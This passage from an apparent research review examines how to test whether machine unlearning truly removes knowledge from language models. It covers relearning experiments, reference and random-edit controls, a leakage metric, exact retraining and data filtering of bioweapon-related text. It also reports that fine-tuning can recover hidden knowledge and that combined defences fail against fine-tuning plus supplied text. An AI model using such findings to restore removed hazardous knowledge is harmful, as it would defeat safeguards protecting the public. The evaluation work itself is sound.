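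Zhou (2026) ran a comparison of this kind with invented facts in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. A small language model learned some of the facts. For the others, it saw the same names and possible answers equally often, but never saw which answer belonged to which name. Zhou then trained the model on about 3,000 new facts, paused when it had partly forgotten the old ones, and taught it each old fact directly.

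The model learned facts faster if it had once known them. Averaged over measurements during the first 16 updates, the log-odds of these facts rose by 0.177 nats more than those of the control facts, equivalent to moving from a probability of 50% to 54%. Relearning a fact took about 18% fewer updates than learning a completely new one. Facts for which the model had learned a wrong answer had no such advantage, so practice with the question did not explain it.

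The saving was real but small, so most of the speed of relearning in this experiment came from general ability. The comparison with unlearning is limited because the forgetting was a side effect of other training and was incomplete. The once-known facts still had an advantage when relearning began, although the saving remained after Zhou adjusted for it.

General ability is a weaker explanation for higher scores when the training data doesn't contain the tested facts. A model can't work out an invented person's birth year from general ability, which is why Deeb and Roger's model without that knowledge reached only 31.2%. But scores can rise for other reasons even then. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on documents containing deliberately false biology often raised the scores of models that had never learned the subject. They suspect the documents helped the models exploit patterns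 in the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set of questions, so they used stricter versions.

### The comparison a tester needs

A tester should therefore give at least three models the same further training: the erased model, a reference retrained without the forgotten data, and a copy of the original with a random edit of the same size as the erasure. The reference shows how well a model can do without the knowledge. The randomly edited copy tests whether the training can bring out knowledge that is still there, and whether general damage could explain a low score for the erased model.

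| Accuracy on the tested facts after training | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Erased model close to the reference, random edit higher | No sign that the knowledge survived |
| Erased model close to the random edit, reference lower | The erasure only hid the knowledge |
| All three about the same | The test cannot tell knowledge from general ability |

Sharma and Khattar's result cannot be placed in this table because their erased model matched the random edit but they had no retrained reference to compare it with.

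It also matters whether the tester compares final accuracy or the gain during training. Let $A_E(b)$ and $A_R(b)$ be the accuracies of the erased model and the reference after $b$ training steps. Then

$$A_E(b)-A_R(b) = \big[A_E(0)-A_R(0)\big] + \Big(\big[A_E(b)-A_E(0)\big]-\big[A_R(b)-A_R(0)\big]\Big)$$

Fazel and colleagues use the last term, which they call leakage, but they measure how highly a model ranks the forgotten facts instead of its accuracy. On one graph, the model unlearned with GraphDPO ranked these facts almost as low as the reference did at the start of further training. Training then raised its ranking of them more than it raised the reference's, and the difference was about as large as the drop from unlearning.

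Leakage measures how well an erasure lasts, but the left side of the equation is a better measure of removal. Suppose unlearning lowers accuracy to 5% while the reference scores 25%, which is chance, and both score 30% after training. Leakage is 20 percentage points, even though the erased model ends up no more accurate than the reference. An erased model that scores 60% both before and after training has no leakage if the reference stays at 25%, yet unlearning clearly did not remove the knowledge.

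Equal training must include an equal search for good training settings, or a method that only makes training harder will look like removal. The tester must also allow for chance. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty of each accuracy at up to 5.5 points, so two independently measured models could differ by nearly 8 points by chance alone. Zhou found that models with the same training history but different random seeds differed by more than the margin he had set in advance for calling two models equivalent.

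### Retraining without the data

Exact retraining removes data by construction. If developers train a new model from random weights on the retained data $D_R$ alone, its weights $\theta_R$ can't contain anything about a fact $Y$ that $D_R$ doesn't contain:

$$I(\theta_R;Y) \le I(D_R;Y)$$

This limit applies to every probe and every kind of further training that adds no new information about $Y$. It holds only if the developers remove every copy and paraphrase of the data and don't reuse weights or generated text from the old model.

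A model retrained without a fact can still infer it from the remaining data. For example, a graph that no longer records someone's nationality may still record their birthplace and national team. Fazel and colleagues found that their retrained references partly recovered deleted facts in this way, so they subtract the reference's gain. Exact retraining guarantees that the deleted data has no influence on the model, which may be what a person requesting deletion wants, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can't infer the same information from other data.

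Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much. The developers would also need to know which data to leave out. This is easy for one person's records, but Siddiqui and colleagues point out that text that teaches someone to make a biological weapon is hard to separate from general biology.

Filtering the data before the first training run avoids retraining, but developers still have to choose what to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on filtered data. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

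The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, whereas earlier safeguards had rarely withstood more than a few hundred. Training on Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores. These models had normal general abilities but relearned slowly, which is evidence that general ability alone does not explain why knowledge returns so quickly after unlearning. They could also serve as the retrained reference in tests of unlearning on the unfiltered model, which has the same design and was trained on the same amount of text.

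Filtering gives no guarantee as strong as the one for exact retraining, because the filter can miss documents and the model can combine harmless facts from those that remain. O'Brien and colleagues measured ignorance with test questions, so their evidence is subject to the same doubts as any other failed attempt at recovery. The filtered models could also still use what they read, and they did well on the questions when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together.
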